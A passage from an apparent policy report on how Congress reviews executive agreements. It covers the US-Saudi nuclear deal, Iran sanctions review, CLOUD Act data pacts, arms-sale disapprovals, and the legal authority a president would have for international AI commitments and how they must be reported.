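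| Inspections | Standard IAEA safeguards | Standard safeguards and the Additional Protocol | Standard safeguards, plus extra checks at sites used for US-Saudi cooperation |

An enrichment plant using American technology could at first enrich uranium to 5 percent, a level suitable for reactor fuel. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 percent. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work needed to reach that level is done by 20 percent. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

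According to press reports, the United States might build and run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. That would keep the centrifuges out of Saudi control as long as relations remained good. The Arms Control Association warns that the Saudi government could seize the plant after a falling-out, or use what it learned from the joint study and from regulating the plant to help a program of its own.

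The extra inspections are useful at the sites they cover, where the IAEA can get access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there. But they apply only to cooperative sites, so inspectors who suspected secret work elsewhere would not have the Additional Protocol's right to visit.

### Side letters and an unwritten condition

The letter sending the agreement to the House speaker is dated August 24. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute, 2026) gives the date as July 24, but this looks like a mistake, since Reuters and others also date the submission to August. The package included the agreement, the safeguards text and an unclassified assessment of the proliferation risks.

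A memorandum from Wright and Rubio, by then secretary of state, also mentioned two confidential side letters on carrying out the agreement, which Congress received. One reportedly covers the preference for American suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) cites reporting that Saudi Arabia may still choose foreign companies that offer better terms. The letters may also deal with what happens if the study does not support enrichment. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could then enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years. If the letters do cover this, some of the most important terms are in documents that members of Congress cannot discuss openly.

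Representative Brad Sherman, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read the public and classified parts. In *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal Opening the Door* (2026), he said the classified part included a blank page labeled "to be filled in later". He concluded that the administration had not met the legal requirement to submit the whole agreement. Outsiders cannot check his account, and section 123 does not say who decides whether a submission is complete. Senators who opposed the agreement still planned on the assumption that the review had begun.

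On July 23, Trump wrote on social media that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognized Israel. He had approved the text a week earlier without that condition, and he submitted it to Congress unchanged. A US official told Reuters that Trump still insisted on the condition (*Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, carried by FBC News, 2026).

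Trump could probably enforce his condition by refusing to take the last diplomatic steps that bring the agreement into force. But he could also drop the condition once the review ended, and Congress would have no further say. A member who supported the agreement only because it might lead Saudi Arabia to recognize Israel would be relying on a social media post. Other members may have taken the condition as a reason not to worry. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he was not comfortable with the agreement but did not think it would happen anyway (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

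### The disapproval resolution

In September, Democrats proposed a measure to strike down the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement (ABC News, *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). On October 15, Senators Merkley and Markey introduced a joint resolution of disapproval. Merkley's office said the Senate could vote on it after November 29 (*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). That is 45 days after the resolution was introduced, which matches the deadline for committee action.

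Some Republicans had doubts as well. James Risch, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had said in November 2025 that the gold standard "has to be included" in a Saudi agreement. John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC urged Congress to reject the agreement. By November 30, Congress had held no public hearings on the agreement, although section 123 requires both committees to hold them. In 2008, the House committee questioned a State Department official about the Russia agreement within a month of receiving it.

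On December 1, Merkley and Markey said they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, which Republicans control until January. The sponsors said they wanted members to go on record. The outcome was still open on December 3, when AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

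The timing also favored the president. In October, senators expected the vote before December 13, according to *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact* (Dunya News, 2026). If the review ends around then, even a resolution that passed both chambers on December 8 would come too late, because Trump could leave it unsigned until the agreement took effect.

### Did the review work?

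The best argument for the Saudi review is that it forced the administration to disclose a good deal. Under an ordinary advance authorization, the agreement could have taken effect before Congress or the public saw it. Instead, experts had more than three months to examine the text and explain what the inspections left out. The side letters' existence also became public. The expedited procedures gave two minority-party senators a way to get a vote that majority leaders might never have scheduled.

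Critics can reply that the agreement was on course to take effect without either chamber voting for it. A failed disapproval resolution would not show that most members supported the terms, since a senator may dislike an agreement and still be unwilling to oppose a president of his own party. The House might not vote at all. Even if both chambers passed a disapproval resolution, Trump could veto it, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain the veto.

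The critics' account fits the terms of the agreement better. The administration gave up both conditions that leading members of each party had demanded, and the review restored neither. If the agreement had needed Congress's approval, Risch would have had to vote on a text without the terms he had called essential. He and a few other Republicans could probably have demanded stronger inspections in return for their votes.

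Still, the agreement may have majority support. The law didn't require a vote, so nobody knows how one would have gone, but Republicans controlled both chambers throughout the review and approved of much else that Trump did over the objections of Democrats.

### What the next Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. If the review is unfinished when the current Congress adjourns for the last time, it will have to start again, and the new majority will have the full period to consider the agreement. But if the agreement takes effect in December, as AGSI expects, the new Congress will have to deal with an agreement already in force.

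The easiest step is to investigate. Committees can hold the missing hearings and call Wright and Rubio to testify. They could ask, for example, whether anyone has filled in the blank page. They can also press the administration to release the side letters. None of this requires the president's signature.

Congress could also pass a law, like the one on China, barring exports until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol. Reagan accepted such conditions, but Trump has rejected this one and could veto the bill. Democrats would have a better chance if they put the restriction in a spending or defense bill that he needed. Congress limited Export-Import Bank support for Saudi nuclear projects for six years, starting in Trump's first term, though it never passed a separate law requiring the gold standard.

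The most important decision, whether to approve Saudi enrichment, may still be years away. The enrichment study will take two years after the agreement takes effect, so it would finish around the end of 2028, shortly before Trump leaves office. No American nuclear supplies can go to Saudi Arabia until the IAEA's board approves the bilateral safeguards agreement and it enters into force. These delays give Congress time to legislate, but the agreement does not guarantee it another review before the two governments approve enrichment. According to i24NEWS's *'The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons,'* Trump's letter to the speaker says that the United States may transfer sensitive nuclear technology for the study, or whenever both governments agree in writing. Under the Russia agreement, such transfers required an amendment, which would almost certainly have gone back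 to Congress. To get a vote on Saudi enrichment, the new Congress would have to pass a law requiring one.

Congress could take up the subject again sooner if the United Arab Emirates asks for terms as favorable as Saudi Arabia's and the United States agrees. The president would then probably have to submit the amended agreement to Congress for another 90 days of review.

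## How have review laws for Iran deals, data-sharing pacts and arms sales worked?

Besides section 123, Congress has passed laws that let it review and disapprove nuclear deals with Iran, agreements on access to electronic data, and arms sales. No disapproval under any of the three has become law, although opposition in Congress has changed several arms sales.

| | Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (2015) | CLOUD Act (2018) | Arms Export Control Act (1976) |
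|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Any US agreement related to Iran's nuclear program, binding or not | A data agreement that the attorney general has certified | A proposed sale above a set dollar value |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 180 days | 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies |
| Default rule | The president may waive sanctions | The agreement can take effect | The sale can go ahead |
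| Fast track for a disapproval? | No | Yes | Yes, though weaker in the House |
| Record | A filibuster stopped disapproval in 2015; in 2026 the administration eased sanctions without waiting | British and Australian agreements took effect | Both chambers passed disapprovals in 1986 and 2019, but vetoes saved the sales |

### A law that reaches nonbinding deals

In May 2015, while the Obama administration was still negotiating with Iran, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, with only one senator voting no. The administration wanted a nonbinding deal, so Congress defined "agreement" broadly. The act covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program under which the United States commits to take action, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not." It also covers annexes, side agreements and technical understandings.

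Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress all of these documents. He must add a report by the secretary of state on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance, and his own certification that the agreement meets American nonproliferation goals and does not endanger security. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, during which the president may not give Iran relief from statutory sanctions. If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, this ban continues for 12 days while he considers a veto, and for another 10 after he issues one.

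Congress's leverage comes from the freeze, because Iran usually wants sanctions relief most. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that an enacted disapproval would bar the president from easing sanctions under the agreement but would not cancel the agreement itself. The act does not give a disapproval resolution a special path to a vote, so opponents of an agreement have to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

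### The votes of September 2015

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Because President Obama submitted the deal to Congress just before the August recess, a special rule extended the review to 60 days, which ended on September 17.

Republicans controlled both chambers and opposed the deal. On September 10, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on a disapproval resolution, two short of the 60 they needed. Republicans tried again on September 15 and 17 and failed both times. The Senate therefore never voted on the resolution itself, and Obama never had to veto it. Forty-two senators sided with him, eight more than he would have needed to sustain a veto.

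Some House conservatives argued that the review had not begun because Obama had not submitted two side arrangements between Iran and the IAEA. The House agreed, 245–186. It then rejected a bill to approve the deal, 162–269, and never voted on disapproval.

If the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 had required Congress to approve the deal, the House's vote against approval would have blocked the sanctions relief. Instead, the act let the relief proceed unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. This rule saved the deal but did not secure lasting support for it in Congress. President Trump withdrew in 2018 without having to repeal any law.

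### The Iran memorandum of June 2026

The law's next big test came in June 2026, when the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war that had begun in February and to negotiate a final deal within 60 days. They signed it electronically on June 14, and Trump signed it again in France on June 17. Congress still had no text on June 16, when Senate Majority Leader John Thune said "We're trying to get it", according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026).

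In the memorandum, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its nuclear program unchanged until a final deal. The United States promised to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately". Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, concluded in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* that the review act applied. He reasoned that Iran had made promises about its present conduct as well as promising to keep talking. Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, two former State Department lawyers who disagree with each other about Iran policy, reached the same conclusion in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026).

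Some Republican senators thought the memorandum did not need review. Josh Hawley called it "a template for further negotiations", and John Kennedy said Congress should wait for a final agreement. Kennedy, Thune and Marco Rubio, then a senator, had signed a 2022 letter telling President Biden that he had to submit any Iran deal to Congress (WisPolitics, *U.S. Sen. Johnson joins colleagues to remind Biden*, 2022).

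Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic Senator Tim Kaine, who helped write the act, did not think a ceasefire with a promise of later nuclear talks would necessarily need review, but thought a deal that already included nuclear terms might. The memorandum's text, released later, included such terms.

The administration relied on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Vice President JD Vance said officials were "quite confident" that they could temporarily lift the sanctions without going to Congress, according to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil*. At the end of June, neither Congress nor the public had seen the opinion, so outside lawyers had to guess at its reasoning. Goldsmith considered several possibilities:

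- The memorandum was only an outline for a later agreement. The Congressional Research Service, writing before it had an official text, thought an "agreement to agree" might fall outside the act.
- The act covered only the 2015 deal. Goldsmith thought this was probably the administration's best argument, but the main provisions refer to any agreement on Iran's nuclear program, and the act has no expiration date.
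- Applying the act in the middle of negotiations would intrude on the president's power over diplomacy. Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court decision that would let a president ignore the conditions on a power Congress had given him for that reason.

### What Congress received

The White House sent Congress the three-page memorandum on June 18, apparently without a verification report or presidential certification, according to Kittrie's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (FDD, 2026). Vance had also mentioned "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them in writing, and the American envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly described a side letter inviting IAEA inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. Congress apparently received none of these either.

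The missing documents suggest that the White House sent the text as a courtesy and did not consider it a submission under the act. Two days earlier, Trump had told reporters that he had not thought about sending Congress the memorandum but liked the idea.

On June 22, the Treasury Department issued a license suspending sanctions on Iranian oil. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute that takes a hard line on Iran, estimated in *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) that the license freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil, worth $8 billion to $9 billion. On July 7, the United States revoked the license and launched new strikes on Iran, which it accused of attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. If the 30-day review period began on June 18, it would have lasted until July 18, so the act prohibited the license for the entire time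 it was in force.

It is unclear whether the 30-day review period began on June 18. If the president has to send the complete package first, as House Republicans argued in 2015, the period never began. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a president who decides the act does not apply could waive sanctions, where other laws allow it, without waiting for a review. Goldsmith disagreed, arguing that the freeze covers the periods the law sets aside for submission and review, so a president cannot escape it by submitting nothing.

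Neither chamber appears to have voted on disapproving the memorandum, and the fighting ended the sanctions relief before Congress or a court could. The negotiating window closed on August 17 without a final agreement, according to Legis1 (2026). The Senate was still voting in late September on whether to halt the war.

Goldsmith had predicted that nobody would enforce the act. Congress was unlikely to override a veto, and a company that competed with Iranian oil sellers would have struggled to prove that the waivers caused its losses. Jonas and Davidson (2022) had already listed the lack of recourse against a "lawless executive" among the act's failures.

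### Should Congress repeal the Iran review act?

Tess Bridgeman, a White House lawyer under Obama, agreed that the act covered the memorandum and wanted Congress to repeal the act for that reason. In Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), she pointed out that the submission and review periods total about 35 days, while the United States had promised immediate sanctions relief. Trump could either break the law or break his promise to Iran, which would risk restarting the war. She thought the act had damaged the American negotiating position in 2015 without adding much serious oversight. If Congress would not repeal it, she wanted sanctions relief to be allowed during the review.

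Senators from both parties favored review. Lindsey Graham, a Republican critic of negotiating with Iran, wanted Vance and the other negotiators to present the final deal to Congress, partly because Iran seemed to understand the agreement differently. Kaine said members had to examine any sanctions relief carefully. Thom Tillis, another Republican, asked how he could take the agreement seriously "if it's a secret deal", according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). James Lankford told Jewish Insider that an agreement meant to outlast the president who made it has to be in a statute, because otherwise "the next president just turns it off".

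Lankford's point is a good argument for an approval vote, but a weaker one for the existing act, because an agreement that survives review does not become law. Bridgeman is right that a five-week freeze fits badly with a ceasefire. But the American negotiators had known about the freeze for 11 years when they promised immediate relief. They could have promised it for late July or asked Congress for an exception like the one it made in 2015, which let sanctions relief under an earlier interim deal continue. Her fallback proposal would also remove most of the act's force, since Congress can stop future oil sales but can't easily get back money that Iran has already received.

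### Data agreements under the CLOUD Act

British police investigating a British suspect may need emails that an American company holds. US law generally bars the company from giving their contents to a foreign government directly, so the police have to ask the Justice Department for help, which can take many months. Under the CLOUD Act, the United States can make agreements that let each country's authorities send orders straight to the other's companies.

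The attorney general, with the secretary of state's agreement, must first certify that the partner and the agreement meet the law's requirements. These include:

- The partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties, both on paper and in practice.
- The partner may not target Americans or people in the United States, and must limit how it handles information about Americans that it collects by accident.
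- Each order concerns a serious crime, identifies a specific person or account, and is subject to independent oversight.
- The agreement does not itself oblige companies to be able to decrypt data.

Nobody can challenge the certification in court. The attorney general must notify Congress within seven days, and the agreement can take effect 180 days after that notice unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval. If a committee has not acted on such a resolution after 120 days, it loses control of it. A revised agreement needs a new certification, but the wait is only 90 days.

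The United States signed a data-sharing agreement with Britain in October 2019 and one with Australia in December 2021. Civil liberties groups urged Congress to reject the British agreement, but neither chamber voted on disapproving either agreement. The British agreement entered into force in October 2022 and the Australian one in January 2024, long after both reviews had ended, so congressional review explains only a small part of the delay.

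Congress had more influence through the conditions it wrote in 2018. Britain, for instance, had to accept the ban on targeting Americans to get an agreement. Congress's silence since then may mean that members were satisfied with the results, or that few of them were paying attention.

Conditions written in advance only help with problems that Congress foresees. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. The CLOUD Act bars the data-sharing agreement with Britain from creating a duty to decrypt, but Britain had issued the order under its own surveillance law. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs urged Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, to press Britain to back down. Gabbard announced in August that Britain had agreed, but later reports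 described a narrower order for British users. Congress's 180-day review of the agreement had ended years earlier. The attorney general must renew the certification every five years, but a renewal requires only a report to Congress, not a new waiting period.

### Arms sales: four vetoes and no overrides

The Arms Export Control Act has produced many more votes, because the president has to notify Congress of each large sale. In the Senate, the sponsor of a disapproval resolution can ask the full chamber to take it from the Foreign Relations Committee after ten days, or five for sales to close allies, and this needs only a simple majority. The House has no such procedure, so a committee there can hold a resolution until the review period ends. Recent bills would use the Act as a model for exports of AI chips.

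Before *Chadha*, Congress could stop an arms sale by concurrent resolution. It came close in 1981, when President Reagan wanted to sell Saudi Arabia five AWACS radar aircraft in an $8.5 billion package. Opponents feared that the aircraft would threaten Israel and that the technology might leak. The House voted 301–111 to block the sale, but the Senate voted 52–48 to let it proceed after weeks of lobbying by Reagan. He promised in writing not to deliver the aircraft until Saudi Arabia had agreed to protect the technology, share information and accept limits on where the planes could fly. Congress later wrote his promises into law.

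In 1986, both chambers passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, by 73–22 in the Senate and 356–62 in the House. By this time Congress had to use a joint resolution, which the president could veto. Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate voted 66–34 to override him, one vote short. The sale went ahead without the Stingers, which had worried members most.

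Other sales changed or stopped without a successful disapproval. In 1985, Congress passed an ordinary law delaying an arms sale to Jordan unless Jordan entered direct peace talks with Israel, and Reagan postponed the sale indefinitely early the next year. In 1987, he withdrew a proposal to sell Maverick missiles to Saudi Arabia after strong opposition in the Senate. Threats from Congress therefore changed sales even after Reagan gained the power to veto a disapproval, but all of these cases involved Arab buyers and unusually large congressional majorities worried about Israel.

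The 2019 disapprovals had much less effect. That May, the Trump administration declared an emergency to eliminate the waiting period for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration also bypassed Senator Robert Menendez, who had been holding up sales of precision-guided bombs because of civilian deaths in Yemen. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 sales, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three in July. The Senate's attempts to override him got no more than 46 votes, far short of two-thirds.

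Resolutions of disapproval have done worse since Trump returned to office. In April 2025, two resolutions by Senator Bernie Sanders against arms sales to Israel got 15 votes each. Resolutions against sales to Qatar and the Emirates got about 40 votes in June. In July, Sanders got 27 votes against a sale of rifles to Israel and 24 against a sale of bombs. These votes showed a shift among Democrats, most of whom opposed the rifle sale, but they did not threaten the sales.

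Much of Congress's influence over arms sales has come from a custom that the law does not require. Before formally notifying Congress of a sale, the State Department consults the chair and senior minority member of each foreign affairs committee, and it has usually waited if one of them objects. One member can therefore delay a sale for months or negotiate changes to it without winning a vote in either chamber. But the administration can abandon the custom. In February 2025, it formally notified Congress of more than $8 billion in sales to Israel while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, still objected. A few weeks later, Secretary of State Rubio invoked emergency authority to speed up about $4 billion in military aid to Israel.

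## What could a president commit to on AI without a new vote in Congress?

Without a new vote in Congress, a president could plausibly share AI safety research, warn other governments about incidents, and promise to grant or refuse export licenses. The president almost certainly could not send foreign inspectors into a company's data center against its will or limit how large a model it trains. Making a promise is often easy, because the executive branch believes it needs no permission from Congress for nonbinding commitments. But the president also needs the authority to carry it out, which is harder when the promise concerns private companies, since they own the leading American models and most of the data centers that train them.

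### What existing law supports

| Commitment | Most plausible existing authority | Is a new statute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Laws on scientific cooperation | No, if the government holds the research or companies volunteer it |
| Incident alerts | The president's diplomatic powers | No for what the government already knows; perhaps, to make companies report |
| Export licensing promises | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No |
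| Inspection of US data centers | Defense Production Act, for American inspectors | Yes, for foreign inspectors at unwilling companies |
| Binding limits on private training runs | None that clearly applies | Yes |

A law on scientific cooperation makes the secretary of state responsible for coordinating major science and technology agreements. It doesn't expressly let him conclude them, but the State Department treats it as authority to do so. *Information described in 1 USC 112b* (2026), a department notice to Congress, cites it for a specimen-sharing agreement with Cameroon. A more specific law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directs the government to support research cooperation on trustworthy AI with "strategic allies", which helps justify agreements with Britain or Japan but not with China.

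Congress can restrict even this kind of cooperation through spending laws. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China, but the office still met Chinese officials. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress could not apply the ban to diplomacy, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the science office had spent the money illegally.

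A president needs little legal authority to commit to sharing alerts about AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 without a vote in Congress, and a president could use the same diplomatic powers to set up an AI hotline. But a company will usually know about an incident before the government does. The president might be able to require companies to report incidents under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. President Biden used the act in 2023 to require reports on the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act authorizes such requirements.

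Promises about exports have the firmest basis in statute. Under the 2018 act, the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips need a license and who gets one. A president can therefore offer a foreign government access to chips, or agree with allies to withhold them. He can also change the policy quickly. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a license.

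Existing law gives a president much less authority for inspections. A president can show foreign experts around a government supercomputer, and a company can invite them into its own buildings. The Defense Production Act lets federal officials inspect business premises when necessary to administer the act, but it makes no provision for foreign inspectors, and its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspections of private chemical plants, is a useful precedent. The Senate consented to it in 1997, but Congress still had to pass a law the next year on how inspectors gain access, including by warrant if the owner refuses. An AI agreement with similar inspections would need a similar law.

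Limits on private training runs would be harder still to base on an old statute. Export controls apply when chips, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners, and an American company training a model at home may export nothing. The 1977 emergency powers act is broader, but it covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Government lawyers could point to a company's foreign investors, but after the tariff decision they would again be asking the Supreme Court to find in that law an enormous power that no president had used before. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce materials toward national defense. To keep a promise to build less, he might try to use it to steer chips away from a company, but that would be a strange use of the act.

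The president could restrain the government's own training runs and ask companies to do the same. But companies could refuse, and a rival power would probably care most about the companies. If the deal also limited American armaments in a militarily significant way, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act would require an Article II treaty or new legislation.

### What the United States has agreed to so far

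Nearly all American commitments on AI are nonbinding. The main exception in form is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty that the Biden administration signed in September 2024. Signing it did not bind the United States, and there is no sign that Trump intends to ratify it. Under the convention, each country may choose how to deal with private companies, so a future president might argue that existing American law already satisfies it and join without a vote. The Obama administration made a similar argument about the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement.

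The second Trump administration has preferred memoranda. In September and October 2025, it signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea, which promise cooperation on AI and other technologies without creating legal obligations. That December, American officials suspended the British deal over trade disputes. Suspending it also required no vote. In November 2026, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). They used a declaration, a form governments generally choose to avoid legal obligations.

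The understandings with China are looser. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. They announced this in separate statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the administration's term for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese statement said "AI" and "in November 2026". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the leaders finished the summit without a formal AI agreement. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the incident channel as still being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet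 Sputnik.

Bessent also announced the most ambitious understanding so far. He told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne gives only his description, with no written text, and he did not define "major". In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted an hour and that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

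President Trump could have signed the Paris Call of November 9, 2026 without asking Congress, so the United States' absence was a policy choice. The French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ten days later, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

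### What the president has to report

For most of these commitments, Congress's only formal role comes from the Case Act, the reporting law that it extended to significant nonbinding instruments in 2022. Since the amendments took effect in September 2023, the State Department has had to report each executive agreement and each covered nonbinding instrument twice: after officials finalize it and after it takes effect. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) explains the timetable:

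- The agency that made the deal has 15 days to send the text to the State Department.
- The department reports it to Congress by the end of the following month. Congress should therefore see a deal finalized on September 25 by October 31.
- The department publishes the text and its legal basis within 120 days after the deal takes effect, with exceptions for classified and some other material.

According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department rules list factors for deciding whether a nonbinding instrument is significant enough to report. These include whether it is important to relations with another country, creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress or the public. An AI incident channel with China would seem to meet all three. If officials decided otherwise, a written request from a senior committee member would still bring it under the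 act.

When officials state the legal authority for a deal, they must cite the specific article or section they rely on, and if they rely on the president's Article II powers, they must explain why. They must also identify any new legal authority they expect to need to carry out the deal. This could be very useful for AI, because a president who promised to limit private training runs would have to either tell Congress that he lacked the power to do so or name the existing statute he thought gave it to him.

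One gap in the reporting rules that matters particularly for AI is the exemption for nonbinding instruments made under military or intelligence authorities. *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, Cato Institute, 2026) cites scholars who learned through a lawsuit that the Defense Department had identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements. The exemption depends on whose authority officials use, so an agreement on a military subject is not automatically exempt. For example, the State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on responsible military use of AI. But the United States and China have agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and it could go unreported if officials make it under the Pentagon's authorities.

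The other gap concerns spoken promises. Officials must put the substance of a binding oral agreement in writing, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit requirement for nonbinding ones. If Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military AI only in conversation, there may be no text to send to Congress, even if a committee chair asks for it.

### Whether the reports arrive

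Reporting of executive agreements to Congress worked badly before the 2022 amendments. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued for the memos that the State Department had sent to Congress with its agreements, and obtained 5,689 of them, covering 1989 to 2017. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they found reason to believe that the reports were incomplete and raised substantial questions about the legal authority for an appreciable number of agreements. They also thought Congress was failing in its oversight role.

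GAO examined the first 18 months under the new rules, from October 2023 to March 2025. The State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments, 90 of them late by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. It was late in reporting 25 percent of nonbinding instruments and 30 percent of binding agreements. It also missed the 120-day deadline for publication about half the time. Officials blamed missing translations, signed copies delayed in the mail and agencies that sent in their texts late.

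These figures cover only the deals the department reported. Nobody knows how many it missed, because it does not ask agencies to confirm that they have submitted everything. The amended law also required it to give its employees a way to report violations, but it had not set one up by May 2026. The department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations but rejected the one on asking agencies for confirmation.

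The statements of legal authority have been even less useful. Officials generally cited particular laws or constitutional provisions for binding agreements, but for nonbinding instruments they used the same paragraph every time, citing the president's Article II power to represent the country in foreign affairs. GAO found that the department did not ask agencies what authority they had relied on. The standard paragraph may be legally correct, but Congress learns nothing from it about any particular deal.

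Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, believes compliance has worsened since March 2025, and points to unpublished agreements on deportation, Middle Eastern partnerships and trade. He was writing for Lawfare, which has sued the administration over those agreements. No audit yet covers the period since March 2025. GAO will conduct two more reviews, at three-year intervals.

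### Why nonbinding deals escape approval

The president does not ask Congress for authority to make a nonbinding deal, so there is no grant of authority to which Congress could attach conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department relied on Article II alone in every statement on nonbinding instruments it had published through July 2026. Officials can also start doing what they promised without waiting for a vote, using powers they already have.

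Promises about chips and research are the easiest to make without Congress, because existing law already gives the president wide discretion over them. Congress can limit that discretion, for instance by amending the export control law to block a chip deal, although the president could veto the bill. A president who promised to cap private training runs would still need a statute to compel the companies, whatever form the agreement took.

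Defenders of nonbinding deals can fairly argue that Congress has less need to approve them because the next president can drop them. This is a good argument for a hotline, but it is weaker for exports and research because the United States cannot easily take back chips it has shipped or knowledge another government has gained.

Reporting lets Congress read a deal's terms, hold hearings and legislate, which it cannot do if the deal is secret, but it gives Congress no power to stop the deal. The State Department reported the June 2026 memorandum with Iran as a nonbinding instrument, but reporting it under the Case Act did not delay the oil waivers. Only the Iran review act required a wait, and the administration did not comply. Under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a late report or other breach of the reporting procedures does not change the validity of a binding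 agreement or the status of a nonbinding one.

Congress has twice tried to enforce reporting by denying money for unreported agreements, in fiscal years 1988–89 and 2005–07. Those bans ended as soon as the department sent the text, so officials lost little by being late. Nixon proposes making the cutoff automatic for any late report and keeping it in place until Congress votes to lift it. That would seriously threaten an agreement that needs a budget, such as a joint research program, but it would matter much less for a promise to approve chip exports, which costs the government almost nothing to keep.

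## Which form would give Congress most control over AI commitments?

After-the-fact approval gives Congress the most control over a major AI agreement, because the agreement fails unless majorities of both chambers vote for it. But it is poorly suited to technical details that change every few months, and it could block an urgent agreement. A narrowly written advance authorization is better for small commitments that recur often. Under review-and-disapproval schemes, Congress learns a lot about agreements but can rarely stop them.

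| | Ex ante authorization | Review-and-disapproval scheme | Ex post approval |
|---|---|---|---|
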